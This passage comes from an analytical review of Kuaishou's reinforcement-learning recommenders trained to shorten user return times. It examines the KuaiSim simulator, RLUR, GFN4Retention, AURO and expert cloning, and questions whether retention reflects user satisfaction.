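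Earlier requests may still matter through the personal bias. The network that computes this bias uses the user's state, which includes the encoded history. After every request, the program adds the list, the responses, the leave signal and the return time to this history. A session full of clicks therefore changes the state, which may raise the personal bias. According to *Online simulator for RL-based recommendation*, developers train the return model on records that pair an encoding of a session with the number of days until the user came back. The network can thus learn which kinds of session tend to precede an early return.

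This second route has a weakness. Heavy users click a lot and also come back the next day, so the network may learn to predict an early return from a history full of clicks, even if clicks have no effect on it. A recommender could then shorten a light user's simulated return time by making her history look like a heavy user's. How much it could shorten that time depends on how heavily the network relies on the history. The profile also includes a label for how active the user is, which the recommender cannot change, and the network may rely mostly on that label.

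One experiment suggests that what happens earlier in a session has limited influence. Zhao and colleagues trained a recommender to shorten return times and varied the maximum session length from 5 to 30 requests. In their plot, the average return time changes by only about 0.3 days across this range, and it is lowest at 20 requests. (The text gives return times of 2.2 to 2.3 days for the other settings, but the plotted values lie above 3.5.)

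The return rule also cannot represent a routine. If a user has come back at eight o'clock on ten successive mornings, her history contains the earlier return times, but the module has no clock and no variable for the strength of a habit. The shortest return time is one day, so a recommender trained in KuaiSim gains nothing by making people check more often within a day, even though a platform that measures return time in hours would reward that.

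### Everyone comes back within ten days

Zhao and colleagues restrict return times to between one and ten days, because almost no returns in the log took longer. The limit hardly matters for active users. With p = 0.5, only one wait in a thousand would be longer than ten days, but with p = 0.1, 35% would be. If the program records all of these as ten days, the mean return time falls from 10 days to about 6.5. Zhao and colleagues mention less active users who return only "after several weeks", but the simulator cannot produce such an absence.

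KuaiSim also cannot produce churn. However bad the recommendations are, the user returns within ten days, and her temper resets for the new session. A recommender therefore can't reduce the sum of return times by driving users away, but it can't learn to prevent them from leaving for good either. A policy that would slightly shorten most real users' return times while driving a few away permanently would look like a pure improvement in KuaiSim.

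The log would not have helped much in setting a churn rate, because it records a wait only when someone returns. When almost no recorded wait exceeds ten days, people may rarely stay away that long, or those who do may seldom come back before the recording ends.

### How the researchers tested KuaiSim

Zhao and colleagues compared KuaiSim with four older simulators, among them RecSim, after rebuilding each on the KuaiRand data. They first measured how well each simulator predicts clicks, using AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen video that the user clicked above one that she didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then trained a recommender on each simulator with the same algorithm, DDPG, and recorded its average reward and session length.

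| Simulator | Click AUC | Requests per session | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiSim | 0.7234 | 14.86 | 0.679 |
| RL4RS | 0.6929 | 14.39 | 0.640 |
| VirtualTaobao | 0.6866 | 14.45 | 0.646 |
| RecSim | 0.6842 | 14.05 | 0.588 |
| RecoGym | 0.6729 | 13.55 | 0.535 |

The AUC figures are good evidence that KuaiSim predicts clicks better than the others on this dataset. Its advantage over RecSim is moderate. Out of 100 pairs of videos, KuaiSim puts about 72 in the right order and the rebuilt RecSim about 68. RecSim's designers never meant its supplied user models to match a particular platform, so the score of a version fitted to Kuaishou's logs reflects the rebuilding as much as the original.

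Session length and reward are much weaker evidence. Zhao and colleagues take the higher values as a sign that KuaiSim matches the real environment and so trains better recommenders, but they don't say where they evaluated the five recommenders. If each one ran in the simulator that trained it, a high reward may only mean that the simulated users click readily. If all five ran in KuaiSim, the one trained there had an advantage. Neither setup involves real users. The researchers also don't compare the simulated session lengths with those in the log, which would have tested the leave module directly.

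Liu and colleagues took more care on this point in their earlier work. They built one simulated environment from the first 80% of the records and another from all of them, then trained recommenders in the first and evaluated them in the second. This makes it harder for a recommender to succeed by exploiting quirks of its training environment. But both environments use the same temper rule, so the evaluation would not reveal a mistake in that rule. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), which uses a different simulator based on KuaiRand, also separates its training and evaluation models, and describes the resulting scores as "model-based surrogates for user feedback" rather than observed engagement.

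### Why matching return times is not enough

The evidence for the return module is that its return times follow the same kind of distribution as those in the log. Matching the log is a sensible requirement, but it doesn't test whether better recommendations make people come back earlier.

Imagine a platform where half of all sessions end with a reward of 0.2 and the other half with 0.6, and where 60% of users come back the next day. Three different accounts of its users fit this figure:

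| Effect of a better list | Next-day return after reward 0.2 | Next-day return after reward 0.6 | Overall now | Overall if every reward rises by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brings people back sooner | 50% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Lets people stay away longer | 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The first row is KuaiSim's rule with the other terms at 0.4. The third describes users like the man with the dripping tap, who needs the app less after it has helped him. These two rows have the same distribution of return times, because in both, half of the sessions have a return probability of 50% and half have 70%. The second row's distribution is nearly the same, with 24% of users returning on the second day, compared with 23% in the other two. A researcher who looked only at return times could not tell the accounts apart, even though a better recommender would have opposite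 effects under them.

Researchers could also check in the log whether users returned sooner after sessions with higher rewards. That would distinguish the first row from the third, but it would not show that the recommendations caused the earlier returns. A commuter who spends an hour on the train every day has time to click on many videos and returns daily, whatever the recommender shows her. To measure the effect, researchers would have to vary the quality of recommendations at random and compare how soon people come back.

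KuaiRand contains a small experiment of this kind. Its random replacements gave some users a video that suited them and others one that didn't, and the log records when each user returned. One video among many is a weak treatment, but with more than a million replacements even a small effect might be detectable, and an estimate of it could replace the assumed value of λ₁. Zhao and colleagues used the random videos to obtain unbiased click data and did not report a similar analysis of returns.

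The assumed value of λ₁ also affects work beyond the original paper. Zhao and colleagues used the return module to compare three methods for shortening return times, and researchers later trained GFN4Retention, another method from Kuaishou, in KuaiSim. Because λ₁ is positive, lists that earn more clicks and longer views bring simulated users back sooner. If λ₁ were zero, lists would affect return times only through the user's history. If it were negative, the same training methods would learn to bring users back by showing them videos they were less likely to click.

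## Reinforcement learning on return time at Kuaishou

KuaiSim's simulated users return according to a rule its designers chose. Kuaishou also trains a recommender on real users' return times, using RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention), a method that was already running in the app when Cai and colleagues published it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* notes that reinforcement learning for retention typically needs carefully designed reward functions, and most of RLUR's components exist because raw return times are hard to learn from.

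### Eight weights for each request

At every request, RLUR's policy sets eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each prediction about a candidate video: watch time, a short view, a long view, a like, a follow, a forward, a comment and a visit to a personal page. The user gets the six videos with the highest weighted totals. The program draws the weights at random from a bell curve, whose center and width the policy sets, so that it keeps trying new combinations.

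The policy bases its choice on the user's age, gender and location, statistics of past feedback, the videos and responses from the last three requests, the context of the request and the candidate videos. It can only change the balance between the predictions. For instance, if users who see many videos that lead people to follow the creator tend to come back early, the policy can favor those videos.

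None of the eight predictions is about whether the user will be satisfied with a video or dislike it. The weights also can't be negative, so the policy can ignore a prediction but can't count it against a video.

### Discounting by session

RLUR tries to minimize a discounted sum of return times:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the return time after the current session, T₂ the one after the next session, and so on. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.95, which worked best in their system.

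The program learns from individual requests, but only the last request of a session has a return time attached. Every other request has a reward of 0. The researchers therefore use two discount factors. The factor is 1 between requests in the same session, so the return time counts in full at every request that led up to it, and 0.95 between one session and the next.

Applying a discount factor of 0.95 at every request would quickly shrink the weight of later sessions. *ResAct* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2022), an earlier method for the same problem, used data from a short-video platform with about four requests per session. At that rate, the return time ten sessions ahead would count for 13% of its value, compared with 60% under RLUR's rule.

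Discounting every request would also let a policy reduce the return-time penalty by postponing it, a side effect that Cai and colleagues don't mention. Seen from the first request, a ten-hour absence would count as 8.6 hours after a session of 4 requests, but only 1.4 hours after a session of 40. The policy would gain by keeping people in the app longer, even if they stayed away just as long afterwards. A discount factor of 1 within the session removes this incentive.

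Counting in sessions also shortens the policy's time horizon for frequent users. A return time loses half its weight after about 14 sessions, which is about three months for someone who opens the app once a week but less than a day and a half for someone who opens it ten times a day. For the more frequent user, return times a week ahead get only about 3% of full weight. If heavy users regret their routine after a month and cut back, the objective gives almost no weight to the longer return times that follow.

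### Separate critics for return and immediate reward

One critic in RLUR estimates the discounted sum of future return times. Because it gets little information per session, Cai and colleagues added a second critic that estimates future immediate rewards (seconds watched plus the number of interactions). Watch time is an obvious choice for Kuaishou's single-column view, where videos play automatically. *KuaiRand* (2022), the paper on the dataset behind KuaiSim, describes viewing time in that view as an important sign of satisfaction.

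The researchers justify using immediate rewards by saying that feedback and return time are "positively correlated". They presumably mean that people who watch more come back sooner, although the phrase literally means that they stay away longer. They give no figure for the correlation, and heavy users would produce one whatever the recommender showed them.

The second critic's total also includes a novelty bonus, which uses random network distillation to reward the policy for reaching situations it has rarely seen. The program creates two neural networks with random settings, freezes one, and trains the other to reproduce its output for each user's behavior history. The bonus is the trained network's error, which is small for histories similar to many it has seen and large for unusual ones. The bonus therefore measures how new a user's history is to the program. Showing people videos that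 are new to them increases the bonus only if their histories become unusual as a result.

Having two critics keeps the frequent immediate rewards from drowning out the return times while the program learns to estimate each. The policy's loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, then combines them:

loss = 1.0 · (estimated return times) − 1.0 · (estimated immediate rewards and novelty)

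The loss gives the immediate rewards and return time equal weight, although they are measured in different units. If a session has four requests and the user watches for 60 seconds after each, the immediate rewards add up to 240, and a like is worth as much as one more second of watching. RLUR measures return time on a scale that ends at 3, as described in the next part. Increasing watch time by 1% would improve the loss by 2.4 for this session, while halving a return time from 1 to 0.5 would improve it by 0.5.

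With the published settings, RLUR might mainly be maximizing watch time. The engineers may have rescaled the two parts of the objective to a similar size, but Cai and colleagues don't mention doing so. Even if the parts were equal in size, watching and interaction would make up half of the objective. We therefore can't attribute RLUR's effects to the return-time reward alone.

### Scoring a return against a prediction

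The raw return time says more about the user than about the recommender. Someone who comes back after three hours may always do so, and someone who comes back after two days may be unusually early. Cai and colleagues therefore divide the actual return time by a predicted one:

score = actual return time / predicted return time, limited to at most 3

Lower scores are better. A user who returns exactly when predicted gets 1, and one who returns in half the time gets 0.5.

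To predict return time, the researchers first find the threshold that 60% of sessions' return times fall below. They train a model to estimate the probability that a given session's return time will also fall below it, then multiply the probability of a later return by the threshold. If the threshold is 10 hours and the model estimates a 60% chance of an earlier return, the predicted return time is 0.4 · 10 = 4 hours.

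This number is a lower bound on the average return time, by a result called Markov's inequality. If 40% of returns take at least 10 hours, the average must be at least 4 hours, but it can be much more. For very regular users the bound is far too low. The table uses an invented threshold of 10 hours:

| Chance of return within 10 hours | Predicted return time | Score if back after 2 hours | After 8 hours | After 30 hours |
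|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 hours | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| 60% | 4 hours | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 98% | 12 minutes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The user in the last row almost certainly returns within 10 hours, so the formula predicts 12 minutes. Unless she returns within 36 minutes, she gets the worst score, 3. A policy can learn very little from her because she gets that score almost every time. Separate thresholds for frequent and occasional users would reduce the problem, but it would remain for the most predictable users in each group.

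The limit of 3 can also give long absences of very different lengths the same score. If the model predicts 8 hours, a user who stays away for a day and one who stays away for a month both score 3. The limit keeps a few extreme values from dominating the training, but it also penalizes nearly losing a user no more than a modest delay.

Zou, Song and colleagues (2019) handle the differences between users another way in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*. Their reward is a constant divided by the return time. If the constant is 1, shortening a gap from 2 hours to 1 adds 0.5 to the reward, while shortening one from 48 hours to 24 adds only 0.02. A recommender trained on this reward therefore gains most by shortening gaps for people who already open the app often.

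Xue and colleagues wanted to avoid that and turn occasional users into frequent ones, so they compare each gap between visits with the user's own average. If a user averages 8 hours, the recommender earns 1 point for a return within 8 hours, 2 points within 4 hours, and so on up to 5. However, they cap the average at 11.3 hours. If a user who averages 48 hours starts coming back every day, the recommender still earns nothing, because the user has to return within 11.3 hours, like the platform's regular users.

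### How the prediction treats habit

Dividing by a prediction should remove most of the credit the recommender gets for users' existing habits. If a commuter opens the app every morning and evening, a good model predicts this, and the recommender gets no extra reward when she does it again.

A new habit, by contrast, lowers the score until engineers retrain the model. Suppose the student who opens the app at the lift used to visit about once a day. The model estimates a 20% chance that she will return within 10 hours, so its predicted return time is 8 hours, and her usual gap of 24 hours scores 3. When she starts opening the app at every lift and returns after 2 hours, her score falls to 0.25, and the policy moves towards whatever weights it was using at the time. Once the model is retrained on her new behavior, it estimates a 98% chance that she will return within 10 hours, and the same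 2-hour gap scores 3 again.

So RLUR may reward a recommender for creating a habit but not for maintaining it. Cai and colleagues did not test this inference from the formula, and they don't say how often they retrain the model. If the model's inputs include the user's latest return times, it could adjust within days without retraining. Meanwhile, the policy keeps what it has learned, and there are always other users who don't have the habit yet.

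If a user started returning sooner because the videos had become more useful to her, the score would likewise give credit only until the prediction adjusted.

The score also depends on whether the model's inputs include what the user watched during the session. If they do, an excellent session may lead the model to predict an early return. The predicted and actual return times then both fall, so the score hardly changes and the recommender gets little credit for the session. Restricting the model to information from before the session would avoid this. Cai and colleagues call the model "session-level" but don't list its inputs.

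### Frequent users and outdated data

Frequent users also supply most of the training data. Someone who opens the app five times a day contributes 150 sessions a month, compared with 15 from someone who opens it every other day. To prevent frequent users from dominating, Cai and colleagues train separate policies for high-activity and low-activity users. They write that the two groups differ in "habit", apparently meaning usage patterns. The split lets RLUR learn different weights for bringing each group back, but neither policy can distinguish frequent users who enjoy the app from those who open it automatically.

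Return times also arrive late. The policy may have changed by the time a user comes back, so the program learns from choices that an older version made. If the new policy would make very different choices, the old data contain little information about their effects, and training can become unstable. A common remedy is to penalize departures from the old behavior, but the researchers found that this either failed to stabilize training or made learning from the data too inefficient.

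They instead use what they call soft regularization. Samples on which the new and old policies differ more are supposed to count less. The program compares the probability p that the current policy gives to a choice with the probability q that the old one gave it, and multiplies the loss by

e^(max(λ · (log p − log q), 0))

with λ = 1.5. The printed formula does not do what the text describes. If the current policy is twice as likely to make the choice, the factor is about 2.8, so the sample counts more. It can never fall below 1. With a minus sign in front of the exponent, the factor would be 0.35, which fits the description. Anyone who reimplements RLUR should check this line.

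### Results in the simulator

Cai and colleagues first tested RLUR on a simulator they built from the KuaiRand data. They compared it with TD3, a general reinforcement learning method, and the cross-entropy method (CEM), which tries many sets of weights, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. They also tested two simple variants of RLUR that learn only from return times, without the additional techniques.

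| Method | Average return time (days) | Next-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 58.7% |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 59.2% |
| Simple RLUR, γ = 0 | 2.001 | 59.6% |
| Simple RLUR, γ = 0.9 | 1.961 | 60.1% |
| Full RLUR | 1.892 | 61.8% |

Full RLUR shortened the average return time by 0.144 days (about three and a half hours, or 7%) compared with CEM. Zhao and colleagues list the same results for CEM, TD3 and full RLUR in their KuaiSim benchmark, with standard deviations of 0.010 to 0.012 days over five runs. RLUR's lead is much larger than these deviations, but the 0.008-day difference between TD3 and the simplest variant is smaller than them and may be chance.

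The two simple variants differ only in the discount factor. Optimizing for returns beyond the next one shortens return time by another 0.04 days, so a session in KuaiSim also affects later returns, which the simulator allows through the user's history.

The largest improvement, 0.069 days, comes from adding all the remaining techniques together. Cai and colleagues don't test them separately, so we can't tell which ones helped. The immediate rewards likely did, because KuaiSim's return rule adds the immediate reward to the probability of a next-day return. The identical results suggest that both papers used the same simulator. If so, a method that also optimizes for immediate rewards is bound to do well, and its success isn't evidence that real users return sooner when they click and watch more.

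The simulator is also a poor test of what RLUR does within a day, because its minimum return time is one day. Among the nearly 100,000 users in Xue and colleagues' data, three quarters had an average return time below 11.3 hours, and a quarter were below 4.3 hours. The simulator therefore cannot represent most of the returns that a short-video platform could speed up.

Other researchers have since used RLUR as a baseline in KuaiSim. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (2024), for example, compares it with GFN4Retention.

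### The live test

Cai and colleagues then randomly divided real Kuaishou users into two groups. RLUR set the weights for one group and CEM for the other. They left out TD3 because its training was unstable. After more than 100 days, RLUR's group was ahead on all four reported measures:

| Measure | Difference from CEM |
|---|---|
| App opens | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Next-day retention | +0.053% |
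| Seven-day retention | +0.063% |

These differences are small, but on a platform with 100 million daily users, 0.2% is 200,000 people. The researchers say that differences of 0.1% in daily active users and 0.01% in retention are statistically significant on short-video platforms. They don't report confidence intervals for this test.

The random split makes this much better evidence than the simulator results. A holiday or a news event would affect both groups, so RLUR very probably caused the extra visits. Oddly, RLUR's lead grew slowly for 80 days, rose sharply until day 100 and then leveled off for app opens. Cai and colleagues attribute the increase to continued training but don't explain why it sped up so late.

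App opens rose by more than the number of daily users. People who used the app on a given day opened it more often on average, whichever way "app open frequency" is defined. If it means opens per person in the group, opens per active user rose by about 0.25%, because 1.0045 / 1.002 ≈ 1.0025. If it already means opens per active user, the rise is the full 0.45%. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, a 0.45% increase is about one extra visit every three weeks. An average this small could also hide a minority whose behavior changed considerably, and the researchers do not report how the effect was distributed.

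In the simulator, RLUR raised next-day retention from 58.7% to 61.8%, a relative increase of 5.3%. The live increase was 0.053%, a hundred times smaller, or about 60 times smaller if the live figure is in percentage points. The live version of CEM may have been better tuned than the simulated one, and Kuaishou's real users may have been harder to influence because most already came back every day. But simulated users appear to respond far more strongly to recommendations than real ones, which would happen if the simulator assumes too large an effect of a good list on return.

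### Does retention reflect satisfaction?

For their premise that retention reflects satisfaction, Cai and colleagues cite three earlier works. None of them provides good evidence for it.

*Returning is Believing* (2017) models how users click and return, and tests its method on a log of news recommendations from Yahoo's front page. Its objective is the total number of clicks, so a return is valuable because the user can click again. That is a good reason for a platform to want returns, but it doesn't show how people feel about their visits.

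Zou, Song and colleagues argue explicitly that users will use a system more often when they are satisfied with its recommendations, and conclude that the time between visits can reflect satisfaction. The first claim, even if true, isn't enough to support the conclusion, because people may also return often for other reasons. They also describe satisfaction as consisting of instant engagement, such as clicks and purchases, and long-term engagement, such as opening the feed repeatedly, so frequent visitors count as satisfied whatever they think of the app.

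Xue and colleagues, whose team overlaps with RLUR's, call short return times and long sessions "long-term engagement" and speak of user "stickiness". They write in their ethics statement that because the method increases how long and how often people use the product, "it will inevitably cause addiction issues". They suggest weakening personalization for some users, for example based on age. They didn't measure addiction, so their evidence doesn't support "inevitably". Still, a work RLUR cites for the link between retention and satisfaction warns that pursuing retention can harm users.

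The live test could have examined the link directly by asking users in both groups whether they were satisfied. Kuaishou had a way to do this. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023), published the same year, reported questionnaire results from another live test on the app. A model that used signs of disinterest, such as only glancing at a video, raised the share of positive answers by 1.060% and reduced the share of negative ones by 0.089%. People also used the "reduce similar videos" button 0.251% less often. Cai and colleagues report neither questionnaire answers nor use of this button for RLUR, so the additional visits could have come from people who liked the app more, people who had become more used to opening it, or both.

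Li and colleagues later trained a Kuaishou recommender on questionnaire answers about satisfaction. In a week-long test in two parts of the platform, satisfied answers rose by 0.929% and 0.531%, dissatisfied ones fell by 0.652% and 1.129%, and a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.042% and 0.043%. Improving satisfaction can therefore go along with slightly higher retention, although watch time also rose by about half a percent and may have contributed. Improving retention doesn't necessarily improve satisfaction, because a policy trained to bring people back can use any setting of its eight weights that makes them return sooner, including ones that leave satisfaction unchanged or lower it.

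## Later retention methods at Kuaishou

RLUR assigns a session's full return time to every request in that session. If a user sees three dull lists and one excellent one and comes back the next morning, all four get the same score. GFN4Retention, the method in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, tries to divide the credit among the individual recommendations. It treats return as an estimate of how satisfied the user was when the session ended, and works backwards from that estimate to each recommendation. The paper assumes this link between return and satisfaction but does not test it.

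### Generative flow networks

A generative flow network builds something step by step and learns to produce each possible result with a probability proportional to its reward. Most reinforcement learning methods instead look for the choices with the highest total reward. If the only two possible results earn 3 and 1, a program that maximizes reward settles on the first, while a flow network produces it three times out of four. The flow network therefore keeps trying alternatives, which helps when rewards are noisy, as return times are.

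In GFN4Retention the result is a whole session, and each recommended list is one step. One can picture water running through branching pipes from the start of a session to its possible endings, with the amount that reaches each ending equal to that ending's reward. The network learns three quantities:

- F(s), the flow through state s, meaning the user's profile and history at that moment
- P_F(s′|s), the share of that flow that goes on to the next state s′
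- P_B(s|s′), the share of the flow in s′ that came from s

The water that leaves s for s′ must equal the water in s′ that came from s. This is the balance condition:

F(s) · P_F(s′|s) = F(s′) · P_B(s|s′)

Training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides. It also moves the flow at the end of the session towards the observed reward. Since neighboring flows have to match, the reward at the end determines the flow one step earlier, and so on back to the first list.

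Suppose a session consists of a single list, A or B. Users return one day after A and two days after B. In the live version, the retention reward is 1 divided by the return time in days, which gives 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The total flow is 1.5, so the policy should show A with probability 1/1.5, or about 67%.

Only the ratio between rewards matters. If we ignore a constant that the researchers use to steady training, cutting a gap from 48 hours to 24 doubles the reward, as does cutting one from 2 hours to 1. Zou, Song and colleagues also use the reciprocal of the return time, but they add up the reciprocals, which favors people who already visit often. GFN4Retention avoids that bias but still treats a long absence as a sign of a bad session. The man with the dripping tap came back after a month, so his repair video gets a reward of 1/30. The policy is trained to show it to him 30 times less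 often than a list that would have brought him back the next day.

### Combining return with immediate rewards

A user may come back early after a session with one relevant video and one irrelevant one. The return can't tell the two apart, but her clicks and watch time can. The researchers therefore multiply the retention reward R by a term for the immediate rewards r₁, r₂ and so on:

combined reward = R · e^(α · (r₁ + r₂ + …))

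The sum leaves out the last step of the session, and α sets how much the immediate rewards count. It is 1 in the main experiments. If F now stands for the flow of the retention reward alone, the balance condition becomes

F(s) · P_F(s′|s) = e^(αr) · F(s′) · P_B(s|s′)

where r is the immediate reward for the list shown in state s. A list becomes more probable if it earns more immediate reward or leads to a state from which users tend to return early. In the example above, suppose list B also earns 0.7 more immediate reward than A. Because e^0.7 is about 2, this makes up for the extra day of absence, and the policy shows each list half the time.

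The immediate rewards are summed over the session, so a longer session earns more even if no single list gets better. If every list earns 0.5, four lists multiply the retention reward by e², or 7.4, and eight lists multiply it by e⁴, or 55. Going from four lists to eight raises the reward slightly more than bringing the user back after one day instead of seven. In the live version the immediate reward is "normalized watch time", and without knowing its scale we can't tell whether returning or watching affects the reward more.

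### Results in KuaiSim

The researchers trained GFN4Retention and five other methods on KuaiSim's simulated users. SAC, like TD3, is a general reinforcement learning method, and DIN is a network that infers a user's interests from past behavior.

| Method | Return time (days) | Click rate | Like rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2.382 | 0.800 | 0.852 |
| SAC | 2.373 | 0.801 | 0.857 |
| DIN | 1.947 | 0.773 | 0.812 |
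| CEM | 1.889 | 0.762 | 0.804 |
| RLUR | 1.786 | 0.789 | 0.831 |
| GFN4Retention | 1.496 | 0.805 | 0.862 |

GFN4Retention's return time was about seven hours, or 16%, shorter than RLUR's. The results table marks this difference as statistically significant, but not GFN4Retention's small advantages in clicks and likes. On the MovieLens film ratings, GFN4Retention's return time was 1.479 days and RLUR's was 1.723 days, also a significant difference.

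The like rates are higher than the click rates, which is very unlike real behavior. Users clicked on 17.6% of the randomly inserted videos in KuaiRand and liked 0.48%, according to *AURO* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2023). Unless the GFN4Retention team rescaled the figures, their simulated users like videos far too often.

AURO, another Kuaishou method for shortening return times, is designed to handle changes in user behavior over time. In the platform's data, the chance of a next-day return was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. AURO adds a network that groups situations by the critic's estimate of how well the current policy will do in them, so that the policy can detect a change and adapt. It also tries out several variations on each choice and keeps the one with the highest critic score. In a version of KuaiSim whose leaving and returning probabilities changed from episode to episode,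 the return time was 1.531 days with AURO and 1.706 days with RLUR.

Three methods appear in the tests of all three teams, including the original RLUR tests by Cai and colleagues:

| Return time in days | RLUR tests | GFN4Retention tests | AURO tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 | 1.889 | 1.858 |
| TD3 | 2.009 | 2.382 | 1.772 |
| RLUR | 1.892 | 1.786 | 1.706 |

TD3 is slightly ahead of CEM in two of the columns and half a day behind in the other. TD3's return time varies by 0.6 days across the columns, which is twice GFN4Retention's lead over RLUR. A return time from KuaiSim therefore means little outside the experiment that produced it, so we can't rank GFN4Retention against AURO by comparing 1.496 with 1.531.

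### Training on return alone

The GFN4Retention researchers also tested their method with parts removed. With the retention reward alone, clicks fell by 45%, likes fell by 5%, and return time rose by 4.7%, to about 1.57 days. They conclude that focusing only on retention is "insufficient for capturing user preferences".

Another variant, which kept the immediate rewards but credited them all at the end of the session instead of list by list, suggests a different explanation. The total reward for a session was the same as in the full method, yet clicks fell by 40% and return time rose by 4%. Most of the damage therefore came from the missing information about which list had earned the clicks. That would make learning harder whatever users prefer. Si and Wei found that clicks in KuaiSim vary little from user to user, so the weaker variants may have failed to find the few videos that almost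 everyone clicks.

Raising α from 1 to 1.5 gives immediate rewards more weight, but it lowered the click rate by 2% and lengthened return times. This also suggests that the results don't reflect only what users want, because otherwise a larger reward for clicks should have produced more clicks.

The simulator's return rule also favors the combined reward. KuaiSim adds the immediate reward to the probability of a next-day return, so clicks are an early signal of when the user is likely to come back. But this can't be the whole explanation. With the published weight of 0.5, losing 45% of clicks should cut the daily return probability from about 67% to 49% and lengthen the return time to roughly two days, but it rose only to 1.57 days. The policy trained on return alone may have found another way to bring users back early, for instance through the user's history, or this experiment may have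 used a weaker link between clicks and returns. SAC also got more clicks than CEM, yet its users stayed away half a day longer.

Researchers could test this by setting the weight to zero and repeating the comparison. If immediate rewards still shortened return times, they would be helping the program learn; if not, the earlier benefit would have come from the return rule. Either way, we still wouldn't know whether real people come back sooner because they clicked more.

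AURO's live test gives some evidence of how real people respond to a reward based on return time alone. Xue and colleagues ran the test for two weeks on a platform section with about 25 million daily active users, comparing AURO with RLUR, which also rewards watching and interaction. With AURO, click-through was 0.33% higher, comments were 0.84% higher, and dislikes were 1.87% lower. This suggests that training on return time alone doesn't have to reduce clicks, but AURO was only one step in a long pipeline, and the other steps limited how far clicks could fall.

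The fall in dislikes is encouraging, since most of the live tests don't report users' negative judgments. AURO raised seven-day retention by only 0.014%, with a stated uncertainty of 0.009%. ESCP, an older method for adapting to change, raised it by 0.012%, so AURO has no clear advantage over it in bringing people back.

Xue and colleagues also tested AURO on MovieLens, which records ratings but not return times as an app would measure them. They assigned a retention reward of 3 to a five-star rating and −1 to a one-star rating. So they assumed that people return because they liked the film, and a good score in this test isn't evidence that return reflects satisfaction.

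### GFN4Retention's live test

In another test, on a commercial video platform, GFN4Retention set the weights for combining predictions in two of the ranking stages. It served 10% of traffic, and the existing system served another 20% as a comparison. The existing system used fixed weights in the first of these stages and another reinforcement learning method in the second.

| Change against the existing system | First ranking stage | Second ranking stage |
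|---|---|---|
| Next-day retention, all users | +0.015% | +0.002% |
| Next-day retention, less active users | +0.069% | +0.056% |
| Watch time | +0.558% | +0.224% |

All of these changes except the 0.002% one are statistically significant. If 80% of users would have come back the next day anyway, a relative gain of 0.015% means about one more returning user per 8,300 users. Less active users responded more strongly, perhaps because many of the more active users already came every day.

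Watch time rose much more than retention, which is unsurprising because watch time was part of the reward. The researchers didn't run a live version that left watch time out of the reward, so we can't separate the effect of rewarding return from the effect of rewarding watching. As with RLUR, they report no survey answers, so we don't know whether people liked the app more.

### Copying what frequent users were shown

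In *Stratified Expert Cloning for Retention-Aware Recommendation at Scale*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) picked out users who already returned often and trained a program to imitate the recommendations in those users' logs. Learning from recorded examples is called behavior cloning. Rewarding a recommender for returns and letting it experiment involves a long wait for rewards and a risk of annoying people, and behavior cloning avoids both.

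The researchers call the frequent users "experts", although the recommendations came from the platform's existing recommender. They sort the experts into levels by a measure such as days of activity per month and train a separate policy for each level. Given a user's state, each policy learns to assign a high probability to the videos shown to experts at its level in similar states.

Plain imitation produced a narrow range of recommendations, so the researchers added a term that rewards variety. For each new request, the program compares the user's state with typical states at each expert level and picks the highest level that is close enough. If no level is close enough, it uses the closest one. It never assigns users to a level below their own past retention, so a very frequent visitor keeps getting recommendations modeled on those given to other very frequent visitors.

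In KuaiSim, the method shortened return time to 1.411 days, compared with 1.496 for GFN4Retention. Training a single policy for all experts instead of several gave 1.423 days, and leaving out the variety term gave 1.449. The experiment defined experts as users who returned within three days, which is not very selective. A simulated user with a 50% chance of returning each day does so seven times out of eight. If a single return time was enough to qualify, many users counted as experts by chance.

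The method got more clicks and long views than GFN4Retention but fewer likes, scoring 0.806 against the 0.862 reported in the GFN4Retention paper, a figure Lin and colleagues give as 0.885. They describe this as a trade-off between "immediate satisfaction and long-term retention". If likes measure satisfaction, users in this experiment came back sooner but were less satisfied, which is hard to reconcile with using return as a measure of satisfaction.

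The live tests ran for more than two weeks on Kuaishou and its lighter version, Kuaishou Lite, each with over 200 million daily users. The tests measured how many days in a week a person used the app.

| Gain in active days | Kuaishou | Kuaishou Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in the first ranking stage | +0.034% | +0.037% |
| Imitation in the second ranking stage | +0.036% | +0.042% |
| Several expert levels instead of one | +0.028% | +0.043% |
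| Total | +0.098% | +0.122% |

For users who are active five days a week, a 0.098% gain is about one extra day of use per week for every 200 people. The number of topics that people regularly engaged with also rose, by 1.31% on Kuaishou and 1.14% on Kuaishou Lite.

The selection of experts doesn't separate users who were well served from those who were already habitual users. Experts include someone who opens the app every evening for a woodworking series she loves, and a student who swipes through unappealing clips on every lift ride. The program copies what both were shown. There is reason to think the second kind is common, because *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports addictive viewing patterns in two public short-video datasets, one of them from Kuaishou, with large differences between users. The method also learns nothing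 from people who gave up on the app.

The live gains rule out the explanation that frequent users came back purely because of their own routines. If that were true, copying their recommendations to other people should have had no effect on how often those people returned. The recommendations may have brought people back by showing them better videos, or by showing them videos that make the app easier to open without thinking.

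Kuaishou could narrow this down with its existing satisfaction questionnaire. Researchers could select only frequent users who say they are satisfied as experts, train a second policy on them, and compare the two policies in a live test. Few people answer the questionnaire, but with hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny share would provide many examples.

### Retention work in 2026

A method for Kuaishou's search function builds return directly into a score that its designers call satisfaction. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFRO*, calculate it after each search as

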